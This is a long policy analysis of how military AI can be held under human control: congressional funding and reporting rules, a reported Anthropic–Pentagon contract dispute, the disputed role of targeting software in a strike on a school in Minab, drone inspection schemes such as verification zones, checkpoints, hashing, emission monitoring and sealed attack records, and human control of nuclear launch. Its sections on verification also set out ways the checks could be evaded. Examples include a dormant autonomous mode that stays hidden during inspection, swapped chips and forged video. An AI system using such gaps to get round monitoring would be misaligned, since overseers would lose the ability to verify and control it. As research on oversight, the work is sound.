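Congress's strongest power is over money. It can forbid spending on a weapon, or withhold funds until the department meets a condition. The committee's bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), often uses the second method. For example, one section restricts the Air Force secretary's travel funds until Congress gets a briefing on a laboratory project. A funding ban works well against a new missile, which has a budget line, a factory and a contractor. It is much less effective against a targeting mode that engineers add during a routine software update, because auditors may see only a payment for maintenance. Fewer people see the budgets of classified programmes, and for the most secret ones the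 law lets the defence secretary limit reporting to the senior members of a few committees.

Certifications require a named official to state that a system meets the conditions. Congress can then hold that official responsible, and officials tend to read more carefully when they have to sign. But a certification is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and it may no longer be accurate after the system's next update. In a classified programme, few outsiders could challenge it.

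Congress has relied most on reporting requirements to oversee autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2025 act requires yearly reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department approves and deploys, including any that received a waiver. The fiscal 2026 act also requires the department to notify Congress in writing within 30 days of each waiver, giving a description of the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. The notice must be unclassified but can include a classified annex. Basumallik and colleagues found that the department need not tell Congress when it extends a waiver beyond the expected period.

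The definitions leave a larger gap. A weapon that the department classifies as semi-autonomous needs no senior review and therefore no waiver, so Congress receives no notice of it, even if the classification is wrong. To find a misclassified weapon, congressional staff would need its technical file and would have to know to ask for it.

Another fiscal 2026 provision has a similar problem. It requires the department to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but defines these as systems with at least 500 users a year and excludes those still in research. The department would not have to assess a secret targeting tool that forty analysts use, however many strikes the tool influenced.

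Reporting also depends on the Pentagon's cooperation, and *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between it and Congress. Some orders don't require the Pentagon to report progress. Congress told it to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026, and three months later Basumallik and colleagues found no public information on whether the committee existed.

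The defence department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, can demand records and interview staff. Senate Bill 4784 would order a year-long audit of how the department manages reservists' network accounts, followed by a briefing to Congress. A similar audit of autonomous weapons could compare what officials approved with what units installed, including in classified programmes if the auditors had the right clearances. But the audit would come after the fact, and it could reconstruct a strike only if the system had kept its logs. The defence secretary can stop an audit on national security grounds, although Congress must then be told.

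Domestic law may restrain the United States quite well, but none of these tools gives a foreign government much reassurance. A rival such as China can read the statute, but it cannot see the classified annex or know whether the committee asked hard questions.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The armed forces buy much of their AI from private companies, which can set their own limits in contracts. One supplier tried to keep such limits in early 2026.

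O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that American forces used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. That month the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Arms Control Today calls unprecedented coercive actions against a prominent American technology firm.

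There is a good case for the department's policy. Elected governments, not companies, are accountable for how a country fights. Commanders who rely on a model need to know that its maker will not object halfway through an operation, and a military with ten suppliers could face ten sets of rules. Congress can ban fully autonomous weapons if Americans want it to.

Congress has not done so. Directive 3000.09 does not prohibit any particular weapon, so "any lawful use" can include using a fully autonomous weapon that passes the review or gets a waiver. Removing the contract term would have removed a prohibition and left only a standard that the department could revise. A supplier also has a practical reason to object, since it may know better than its customer where a model fails.

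Even so, contract terms are a poor substitute for law. Anthropic's terms would have covered only its own models, and the department could buy from a competitor or build its own. Trump's June memorandum makes switching easier by ordering faster adoption of the most advanced models "from multiple vendors". A company can also drop its limits when it needs the business, without a public vote. It may also be unable to tell whether the customer is complying, especially on a classified network where its staff cannot see how people use the model.

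Contracts have the advantage of speed. A company can write a limit into a contract within weeks of discovering a problem, whereas the fiscal 2027 bill took from June to December just to reach a negotiated text. A law could use that speed by requiring certain terms in every military AI contract, so that no supplier loses business by insisting on them. The Senate committee could have gone further, at least on surveillance, where Arms Control Today found its protections less specific than those in other Democratic bills.

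### The school in Minab

The American and Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. A missile hit a school in Minab, close to a military base. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer put the death toll at 175, mostly young girls, while Newsweek (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that about 120 children were killed.

American forces were using the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir that analyses intelligence and evaluates possible targets. Newsweek reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages about one every minute and a half, though many officers would have shared the work.

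The software's role in the Minab strike remains in dispute. Kevin Baker, a technology scholar whom O'Shaughnessy and Oyer quote, argues that old information led Maven to target the school, which had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until 2016 at the latest. Baker blames the people who failed to update the database and those who built "a system fast enough to make that failure lethal". Press reports citing American officials also mention ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. The Pentagon had not released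 its findings by 26 November.

Suppose, for the sake of the test, that Maven proposed the building and an officer approved it. The rules would then apply as follows.

| Rule | Status | Would it have applied? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy, 2023 version | The human-judgment standard perhaps; the senior review no, because a person selected the target |
| Notice of waivers | Law since fiscal 2026 | No, because nobody needed a waiver |
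| Senate committee's provisions | Proposal of June 2026 | Probably, if they cover targeting software as well as weapons |
| House provision on responsible commanders | Proposal of 2026 | Yes, if Maven counts as an AI-enabled system |
| Gillibrand's bill | Introduced only | Yes, expressly |
| Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons | Contract term | No, because a person approved the strike |

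Because the officer approves the strike, it falls outside the strictest existing rules, much as it would under the Geneva draft. CSIS discusses treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which it says would require a new definition. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the department's definitions. A broader definition would bring software like Maven under review, but it could also cover so many ordinary databases and maps that three senior officials could not examine them all.

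Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, avoids that problem by listing "target recommendation for lethal operations" among the applications that would need written approval from an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Before signing, that official would have to ensure that the department had tested the software realistically, documented its known limitations and set up logs good enough for an investigation. The department would normally notify Congress 15 days before first using a category of such software, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances.

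Testing and approval might have saved the school if the tests had shown that Maven relied on old records and someone had acted on the result. But the official would approve a type of software, and officers using it could still accept a bad recommendation. The logs that Gillibrand and the Senate committee want would be more likely to help afterwards, by showing how old the entry was, what warnings appeared and how long the officer looked at it.

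If Baker is right about the cause, a narrower rule might have done more. The law could require targeting software to display the date of the latest evidence for each target. If that evidence was older than a set limit, the software would have to block approval until someone rechecked it. An inspector general could test compliance by sampling the logs, without deciding how much human judgement is "appropriate".

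## Inspecting a weapon to see whether software can fire it

An American inspector general might learn from logs how an officer approved a strike, but a foreign government cannot see those logs. It would also rather know before a war that a rival's drones cannot fire without a person. Researchers have suggested letting inspectors examine part of each weapon in peacetime, or sealing a record of every attack for inspectors to check later.

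A drone might carry two missiles, a launcher, a camera, a computer that recognises vehicles, a navigation system and a radio link to a pilot on the ground. A treaty could let software fly the drone and point out vehicles but require a person to give every order to fire.

### The same drone without a pilot

As with other limits on software, nobody can see from outside whether the drone obeys this rule, and an update could remove the limit after an inspection. Gubrud and Altmann thought it "virtually impossible" to prove that a weapon's software has no autonomous option (*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, 2013).

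Ukrainian military intelligence says Russia's V2U, a small attack drone, can search for and select targets by itself, but that a pilot can also steer it by video over a mobile phone network, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). A treaty that banned only autonomous attacks would allow some V2U flights and forbid others.

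### Zones and checkpoints

Inspectors need to know only whether AI can send an order to a drone's launcher, not whether the drone contains AI. Mittelsteadt points out that a drone is a collection of subsystems, often with their own software, and an operating system coordinates them. Many experts have assumed instead that inspectors would need to see all of a weapon's software, because any part they missed might hide a program that controls the trigger.

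The inspection would go as follows:

1. The parties agree which function a person must control, in this case firing, and which subsystems carry it out.
2. The owner opens those subsystems to inspectors, who can examine the code and hardware. Mittelsteadt calls them "verification zones".
3. The owner keeps everything else closed, as "quarantine zones". Inspectors assume that these contain AI, whether or not they do.
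4. Inspectors trace every instruction that can reach the launcher back to its source. If an order to fire could come from a quarantine zone, they cannot certify the drone. If it can come only from a person, through open subsystems, the drone passes.

The assumption in step 3 makes the secrecy tolerable. Inspectors have already counted a closed subsystem as AI, so an owner gains nothing by hiding AI in one.

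The simplest way to separate the zones is to have no physical connection between them. But the launcher usually needs information from the closed systems, such as the target's position. Mittelsteadt therefore proposes a "verification checkpoint", an interface through which every instruction to the launcher must pass. It confirms who sent the instruction and blocks any that the sender isn't authorized to give. For example, it could accept coordinates from an AI system but reject an order to fire from the same source. The checkpoint does so little that its code could be short enough for an inspector to understand.

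Mittelsteadt's own drone example covers the launcher and the fuel system. Extended to the whole drone, it might look like this:

| Part | Access | What inspectors do |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher and its software | Open | Look for AI and list every input |
| Checkpoint | Open | Confirm that it accepts "fire" only from the pilot |
| Pilot's trigger and the path of its signal | Open | Follow the order from the pilot's hand to the checkpoint |
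| Camera and target recognition | Closed | Assume AI; confirm that it can send coordinates but not an order to fire |
| Navigation, fuel management, operating system | Closed | Assume AI; confirm that it cannot send an order to fire |

Inspecting only the drone would not be enough, because the trigger is not on the aircraft. A program in the ground station could send the order to fire in the pilot's place, and the checkpoint would accept it as genuine. The order may also pass through a closed computer on board. To address this, the trigger could add a cryptographic signature that the checkpoint can test and the closed computer cannot forge.

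If every check passes, the inspectors can conclude that the drone's AI had no way to fire the missiles on that day. They will not have learned how the drone recognises a tank, which is probably the information its owner most wants to protect.

Few existing weapons would pass such an inspection. Mittelsteadt concedes that many have subsystems too interconnected to divide into zones, that checkpoints could slow a weapon down, and that opening any part of it creates a cybersecurity risk. Armed forces would probably have to introduce zones gradually, as they develop new weapons. Mittelsteadt compares this to the United States' destruction of its chemical weapons, which was still unfinished in 2021, more than twenty years after the country joined the treaty banning them.

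The method also works better for drones that carry missiles, where flying and firing are separate functions, than for loitering munitions, which attack by steering into their targets. A loitering munition's navigation system, which Mittelsteadt's method could otherwise leave closed to inspectors, carries out part of the attack. Inspectors could still check that only a person can arm the warhead. But the pilot could arm it early and let the software choose the target, and the munition would still pass the inspection. Zones are therefore least useful for the cheap exploding drones that armies now use in the largest numbers.

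### Looking for AI chips

A state that refuses to show any code might let inspectors look at the circuit boards. Many AI programs run on specialised chips that do many simple calculations in parallel. Mittelsteadt reasons that AI probably does not control the launcher if its electronics contain no such chip and have no connection to one elsewhere. Inspecting the boards reveals fewer secrets than inspecting the software, and Mittelsteadt recommends doing it first to decide which weapons need a closer look.

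Inspecting a weapon for AI chips works only if AI needs such chips and inspectors can recognise them. Mittelsteadt cited a McKinsey forecast that chips built exclusively for AI would make up 70 per cent of the chips in AI systems within five years, but warned that an ordinary processor might be enough for a small drone. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, is more confident and treats the absence of an AI chip as strong evidence that a weapon has no autonomous capabilities. Mittelsteadt's caution seems wiser for small drones, which are so cheap that even a slow or unreliable targeting program may be worth using.

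Finding an AI chip does not prove much either, because a drone might carry one only to navigate when the enemy jams satellite signals. The V2U contains a Jetson module from the American company Nvidia. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* notes that many companies use Jetson computers in defence products, and that a Jetson with a camera can navigate by comparing the view with stored images.

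### Keeping the approved software in place

Mittelsteadt suggests using cryptographic hashing to detect changes after an inspection. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, but even a tiny change produces a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file. The common SHA-256 function, for example, reduces the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis to 64 characters.

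Inspectors could hash the launcher's code when they approve it, keep the resulting string, and hash the code again on their next visit to check that it hasn't changed. A device on the drone might do this regularly and broadcast the result, although Mittelsteadt calls such a device theoretical. Mittelsteadt notes that someone might break the hash function and write altered code that produces the old string. This is very unlikely with the best functions. Bitcoin relies on one, and hackers have failed to break it despite the enormous reward for doing so.

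Two everyday problems seem worse. First, a matching hash shows that a file is unchanged but not that the drone is running it, so inspectors would have to trust whatever reads the drone's memory. Second, armed forces often change their software. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes how Russian engineers use small airframe changes and a software update to adapt a successful design to reconnaissance, attack or carrying supplies. If inspectors hashed all of a drone's software, every legitimate update would look like a possible violation. Hashing only the launcher and the checkpoint would avoid most of these false alarms, because that code has less reason to change.

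Mittelsteadt also discusses anti-tamper methods, which make software slow and expensive to alter. One of them, obfuscation, scrambles a program so that it still runs but people cannot read it. Inspectors could keep a scrambled copy and compare it with the version they find later. Mittelsteadt considers this less secure than hashing, because a working copy reveals some of what the program does and may expose weaknesses. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, estimated that attackers needed only about a day to crack the best obfuscation then available.

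Mittelsteadt's last suggestion is to monitor the faint electromagnetic emissions that processors give off as they run code. After an inspection, a sensor would record the drone's normal pattern and report any deviation from it. The sensor could not read the code or recognise AI, but inspectors would know to come back.

Engineers have had good results with this method on other devices. In *IDEA*, Khan, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues (2019) recorded the emissions of an uncompromised device, then checked whether those of the monitored device deviated from them. The journal version, *IDEA* (2021), reports that they detected every attack from up to three metres away, with less than 1 per cent false positives. Even at that rate, one check on each of 10,000 drones could produce up to 100 false alarms, and each might require another visit.

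Bae, Park and colleagues (2026), with funding from South Korea's defence research agency, tested a harder case in *Exploiting Per-Core Leakage*. They monitored a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer whose processor has four cores that work at the same time and interfere with one another's signals. They trained a monitor on four approved programs, then ran an unapproved program on each core in turn. The monitor scored above 0.995 on every core, where 1 means it perfectly separates normal from abnormal activity and 0.5 is no better than guessing. One of the approved programs was a small neural network, which ran without an AI chip.

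Bae and colleagues suggest using their method to inspect missiles and drones, but they tested it under favourable laboratory conditions. They fixed the processor's speed, which many devices vary to save power, and spent about ten hours mapping the chip, which is needed only once for each type. They also had to place fine probes precisely over each core. On a weapon, this would mean opening the case, which might conflict with military standards on electromagnetic interference, so they propose building measurement ports into the casing. Mittelsteadt adds that emissions change as chips age, that radar jammers and power lines can disturb the readings, and that the emission pattern of a model that keeps learning may change.

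The engineers were trying to help owners find intruders in their own machines, but a treaty inspector has to suspect the owner. The owner would probably supply the reference device and decide what the drone runs during the measurement. If an autonomous mode stays off until a war starts, its code produces no emissions for the sensor to detect during an inspection.

Building the limit into the chip might help with this. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss AI chips with an extra processor that can prove how the chip is configured or enforce a rule on it. A state might use them to show that its drones require a human decision. A processor that enforces the rule also covers future use, whereas the owner of one that only reports can stop the reports at any time. Aarne and Petrie call the idea speculative. Nobody yet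 knows how to turn a treaty rule into something a chip can check, or how to stop an army from swapping in an unrestricted chip when war begins.

### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann propose a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons without opening weapons' software to inspection. The owner would have to show after a particular attack that a person had ordered it. Gubrud (2014) writes in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that checking for human control of each use of force may be possible even if checking for the absence of autonomous weapons is not.

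On the example drone, their scheme would work like this:

1. When the pilot selects a target and orders the missile to fire, the control station records the video on the screen, a view of the pilot's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes for the pilot and the responsible commander.
2. A "glass box", a recorder whose design everyone can examine, stores a hash of this record and the time of the order. The state keeps the record itself.
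3. The control station sends the hash and time to another glass box on the drone, which separately notes when the missile was launched.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes on regular visits.
5. If an attack looks suspicious, the organisation asks for the record, hashes it again and compares the results.

If the control station logged the order at 14:03:10 and the drone logged the launch at 14:03:12, the order could have caused the launch. If the launch came first, or the drone's box held no matching hash, the owner would have to explain the discrepancy. Editing the video afterwards would change its hash, and a spy could learn nothing from the hashes alone.

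In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) proposes that the organisation wait to examine a record until it no longer matters to the fighting, which might take months but probably not much more than a year. The organisation could choose attacks to examine at random or in response to a complaint. Possible grounds for suspicion include a weapon reacting faster than a person could, or a swarm splitting into more groups than a realistic number of pilots could control.

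Random checks would not need to be frequent. If the organisation examined one attack in a hundred, and a state had carried out 200 without a human order, there would be about an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>) of selecting at least one of them. This holds only for recorded attacks. If the state used drones without glass boxes, inspectors would need other evidence that the attacks had happened.

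The hash protects a record from later changes but does not show that the record was true when it was made. Gubrud and Altmann accept that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. A forger would need to have false video ready at the moment of the attack. This was a serious obstacle in 2013 but is probably a smaller one now that AI can generate video.

Jamming can leave gaps in even an honest state's records. If the pilot loses contact just after giving the order, the drone may never receive the matching hash. A drone that destroys itself in the attack also destroys the evidence on board. Altmann suggests that such drones send their data to the control station immediately beforehand, but heavy jamming would block that too. Gaps would therefore be most common on heavily jammed battlefields, where armies have the strongest reason to use autonomous weapons. Inspectors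 could not treat every missing record as a violation.

Altmann thinks the cost would be negligible, because armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks and the necessary software is widely used. The full scheme still needs simulations, tests on hardware and a systematic study of cheating. States could begin without a treaty by giving the hashes to a trusted intermediary, who could later confirm that a recording was authentic.

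### Evidence from captured drones

Nobody appears to have tested Mittelsteadt's zones or the sealed records on a real weapon. The nearest equivalent is the work of Ukrainian specialists who take apart captured Russian drones. They do not need Russia's consent, and they have thousands of lost drones to draw on. Kallenborn recommends investing in such forensic work and argues that if a drone seems unable to receive commands, that is strong evidence that it operated autonomously.

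CSIS reports that Ukrainian analysis of Russian V2U drones found a computer capable of running AI but no communication parts for an operator to use. CSIS concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat. Long War Journal's account, based largely on Ukrainian military intelligence, describes a router and a SIM card from a Ukrainian phone company. Both may be right, since Russia seems to have altered the design over time, so an investigator who examined one V2U could be wrong about another.

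The specialists were more certain about the Orion, a larger Russian drone whose manufacturer had advertised growing autonomy. They found little of the computing hardware that autonomy would need, and CSIS judges it to be an ordinary piloted aircraft with some automated assistance.

Video of attacks is harder to interpret. Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that in footage of one strike by a Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, the flight path looked more like human control than autonomous guidance. But a Lancet operator said in an interview that he can switch on an AI feature that takes over in the final approach. Wreckage and video usually cannot settle whether a person or software was in control, though sealed records could if they were genuine. A drone that destroys itself or encrypts its data may leave investigators with very little evidence.

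### Inspection before use or audit afterwards

An audit is a poor defence against a surprise attack under Nitze's test, which is whether a state can detect a violation in time to respond. If a state secretly prepares 10,000 drones to fire by themselves, the first suspicious record will come from the attack itself. An inspection does better only if converting the drones takes time. A state might remove a software-only checkpoint overnight. But if the launcher has no physical connection to the targeting computer, the state has to rewire 10,000 drones, which takes longer and gives its rivals a better chance of noticing.

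Audits are more useful in a long war, because a government that uses autonomous weapons every day keeps creating new evidence and cannot be sure which attack the inspectors will ask about. This might deter routine violations, provided the government expects some penalty after the war.

States may refuse both methods because each reveals secrets. An inspection exposes part of a weapon's design while the weapon is still in service, and an audit exposes what a commander saw and did, though only after a delay. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inspections of military production sites, mainly to look for exceptionally powerful new weapons, as highly feasible within two to four years, but expects political will and the loss of privacy to be large obstacles.

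A treaty could combine the methods by putting the drone's glass box at Mittelsteadt's checkpoint, since every order to fire already has to pass through it. Inspectors could confirm in peacetime that no order can bypass the glass box, which would make the later audit harder to evade. If inspectors could use only one method, the audit looks more practical for existing drones because armies would not have to redesign them.

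### Which rules the methods could support

Both methods suit a rule that a person must give each order to fire, because inspectors can trace the source of an order in the wiring or look for it in the record. A time limit might also work, because the checkpoint could lock the launcher after an agreed number of minutes and inspectors could read that condition in its code. A limit on area would be harder to enforce this way, because the checkpoint would have to rely on the drone's closed navigation system for its location.

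The Red Cross proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people would still allow some machines to attack tanks on their own, so inspectors would need to know what a weapon is built to target. That information is in the target-recognition software, which Mittelsteadt's method does not let inspectors examine. Even examining it might not be enough. Fujimoto and Benz note that methods for working out what happens inside a neural network are not yet mature enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

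Neither method can establish whether a human made a good decision. Gubrud and Altmann wanted strict standards that would require a commander to hold fire without enough information to tell combatants from civilians independently of a machine's assessment. If the target was at all ambiguous, the operator might have to take one deliberate action to select it and another to attack.

An auditor could confirm those two actions, see what was on the screen and measure how long the operator looked at it. If the operator spent twenty seconds on each of a hundred targets, the auditor would have good reason to ask questions. But the auditor could not tell from a recording whether the operator understood the picture or simply trusted the software, and an experienced officer may need only a few seconds when the target is obvious. If an officer approved the strike on the school in Minab, inspectors using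 either of the two methods would have found that a person gave the order.

A treaty could still require states to keep the records so that investigators could examine them after a disputed strike. In Geneva, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to preserve provisions to make autonomous weapons traceable, and this requirement would be one way to meet those provisions.

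## A required human decision before any nuclear launch

Governments would want to know in advance that no rival's software can launch nuclear missiles by itself. A sealed record might show, months after a drone strike, whether a person ordered it, but after a nuclear launch that would be far too late. The evidence governments would need is in systems that are among the most secret a state has. The United States, Britain, France, China and Russia have all said that people will stay in charge of nuclear weapons, but no treaty requires this, and their statements differ in what they cover.

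### What governments have promised

Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, quotes most of the official wording. In order, and with a failed American bill added, the main texts are:

| Date | Who | Wording | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States, Britain, France | "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Political commitment |
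| February 2023 | United States, for all states to endorse | The same, as something states "should" do | Proposed political commitment; a later version omits it |
| April 2023 | Members of Congress | No money to launch nuclear weapons with an autonomous weapon lacking "meaningful human control" | Bill, never enacted |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political commitment |
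| December 2024 | US Congress, section 1638 | AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" | Domestic law, but only a statement of policy |
| May 2026 | Russia | Human judgment plays "a decisive role" | Political commitment |
| 2026 | United States | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions | Political commitment |

The three Western allies made the broadest promise in 2022. It keeps a person involved in every critical step, because "informing" a decision includes detecting an attack, judging whether the warning is real and drawing up options. In February 2023 the State Department offered the same words to every government in its declaration on military AI. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* described the nuclear paragraph as a central proposal. Kimball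 notes that the version now published omits this language, so a government that endorses it promises nothing about nuclear weapons.

Biden and Xi agreed to less, because their statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could let software detect an attack, assess it and recommend a response without breaking the promise, as long as a leader approved the launch. The two governments published separate accounts of the meeting and did not sign a joint text, but the statement is still the closest Washington and Beijing have come to a shared rule.

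A "positive" human action is one that a launch cannot happen without, such as turning a key or entering a code. A system without this requirement could launch unless somebody stopped it. Section 1638 of the U.S. defence act for fiscal 2025, *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence*, endorses positive human actions but contains no prohibition, penalty or reporting duty. The human actions it mentions carry out the president's decision, and it sets no rule for how the president reaches that decision. It also supports using AI in early warning and planning.

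Congress declared it American policy to keep final authorisation under human control, which has some value when officials write requirements for new systems, but it did not forbid anyone to do otherwise. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, published by Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the provision, goes further and describes it as ensuring that human control.

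Senator Ed Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act in April 2023. It would have barred federal spending on using an autonomous weapon to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select targets for one, without meaningful human control. The bill defined that as control over the choice of target and over the time, place and manner of use. It expired when that Congress ended. The Senate committee's June 2026 proposal to forbid AI in any launch decision has the same aim.

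Russia made its statement in a report to the 2026 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It said that its highest military and political leaders exercise strict oversight, and called this approach "an immutable constant". However, the phrase "a decisive role" could describe either a president weighing the evidence or an officer confirming an order that a computer had prepared.

### Votes and talks up to December 2026

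The UN General Assembly first addressed AI in nuclear command in late 2025. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on 6 November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Mexico proposed it with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations listed the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

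In its 2025 resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, the UN General Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Despite the word "demands", the resolution is a recommendation.

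France and Britain voted against the resolution even though it takes note of their own promise. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a Singapore research institute, reports that the three Western powers objected because the resolution left out the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command. Russia thought the Assembly should wait until the nuclear powers had discussed the matter among themselves. China abstained for reasons similar to the other nuclear powers' reasons. India and Pakistan also abstained, and Pakistan complained that the resolution ignored differences in how states run their command systems and how much they disclose about them.

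The scope of the resolution probably mattered too. It calls for human control over whole command systems, while Biden and Xi had spoken only of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government that wants AI in its warning centres could accept the narrower promise and still vote against the broader one. The Trump administration also has a more general objection. The American delegation, which also opposed a companion resolution on military AI, warned in response to that resolution against "centralized control over a critical technology".

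The Assembly put the subject on its agenda for 2026, but other forums made little progress that year. The NPT review conference ended in May without an agreed outcome, for the third time in a row. Kimball says the five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty had removed every passage committing them to begin disarmament negotiations. Yet the American and Russian promises about human control both come from reports to that conference. In June, UN members spent three days in Geneva discussing military AI. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes this as the first such meeting under UN auspices. Kimball called these exchanges inconclusive. He also said in July that the major nuclear powers had held no sustained talks on how each would put the human-in-the-loop principle into practice.

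On 4 December 2026 the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all nuclear-armed countries to keep their nuclear weapons under human control. According to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report, 75 countries belong to the treaty and another 72 attended as signatories or observers. All nine states with nuclear weapons boycotted the conference, so the appeal shows wide support for human control among governments that have no nuclear launch procedures of their own.

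Perry World House sees more room for agreement on AI and nuclear weapons than on most other nuclear questions, and has started a project to look for measures that both Beijing and Washington might accept. It doubts that Cold War arms control can be adapted to three nuclear peers, and notes that polarised politics in Western democracies could block a treaty even after negotiators agree on one. Russia and the United States have had no treaty limiting their long-range nuclear forces since New START expired in February 2026.

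### What a treaty article would have to specify

Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative agreements must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. A treaty article might do that as follows:

1. A party shall not launch or detonate a nuclear weapon unless a person with authority under its law has decided to use that weapon against that target.
2. At least two people shall carry out the decision by separate physical acts, and the weapon shall be unable to launch without them.
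3. No automated system shall make the decision, issue the order or perform those acts. An automated system may block a launch.
4. A party may delegate the decision in advance only to people, in offices that it names to the other parties. Each of them shall be free to refuse.

The first paragraph mentions the target because launching a weapon and choosing its target can be separate decisions. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to cross an ocean without a crew. If a person ordered it to sea and software later chose which port to destroy, this would satisfy a rule that covered only the launch. The human act also has to come before launch, since nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight.

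Two people are harder to deceive or coerce than one, and most nuclear forces already apply some version of a two-person rule to their crews, but the rule does not cover the decision to launch. The American president alone can order a nuclear strike, so a treaty that required a second person to agree would change the president's authority as well as the role of AI. The article therefore lets each state specify who decides.

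The third paragraph uses "automated system" instead of "AI" so that it also covers simple programs. RSIS uses "AI" in this setting for systems trained on large datasets, not those that follow pre-programmed rules, but a program with ten lines of rules could launch missiles too. A ban on AI anywhere in nuclear command would be too broad, because the recognised nuclear powers already use AI techniques there, as *AI and nuclear command control and communications P5 perspectives* (2024) points out. Kimball's suggestions are broader than a ban on AI launching missiles but narrower than a ban on AI throughout nuclear command. He would put automatic "firebreaks" into command systems to prevent a launch without human approval, and keep AI used for early warning physically disconnected from launch authority. He would also forbid AI-assisted software from selecting targets for nuclear war plans, which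 goes further than the article here.

Delegation is the most sensitive of the four points. A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike wants somebody else to be able to retaliate. Each British prime minister writes sealed letters to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, who would open them if an attack had destroyed the government. Any order in the letters would be a human decision carried out by a human crew, but the prime minister, who might be dead by then, would have made it without knowing who attacked or why.

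The letters would comply with the fourth paragraph if the commander remained free to refuse. Military officers may dislike that condition, because a deterrent that depends on a commander's private judgement is less certain. But without it, a government could "decide" years in advance that its forces should retaliate whenever certain sensors gave certain readings, and call the result human control. A law North Korea adopted in 2022 comes close to this, providing for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. The law doesn't make clear whether people or machines would carry out the strike.

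### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built Perimeter in the 1980s to make sure that it could retaliate even if an American strike killed its leaders. Western writers often call it the "Dead Hand", although former Soviet officers have described a system with people in it. In their account it worked roughly like this:

1. In a crisis, the leadership or the General Staff activated the system and gave advance permission to retaliate.
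2. Sensors across the country looked for the light, shock waves and radiation of nuclear explosions.
3. If they found these signs, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the General Staff.
4. If it could not, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. Those officers could launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

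As described, Perimeter would probably satisfy the article, because officers make the last decision and no launch happens unless they act. The silos that receive the broadcast may have no living crew, but the officers in the bunker have already performed the physical acts. Russia would have to disclose that it has delegated this authority and that the officers may refuse, and it might be unwilling to disclose either.

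The system fails if anyone removes the fourth step. A cable and a few lines of code could connect the sensors' output directly to the command rockets. Soviet planners reportedly considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but outsiders do not know what Russia has changed since the Soviet period. Neither version requires machine learning, so a treaty limited to AI might not cover the best-known case of automation in nuclear command.

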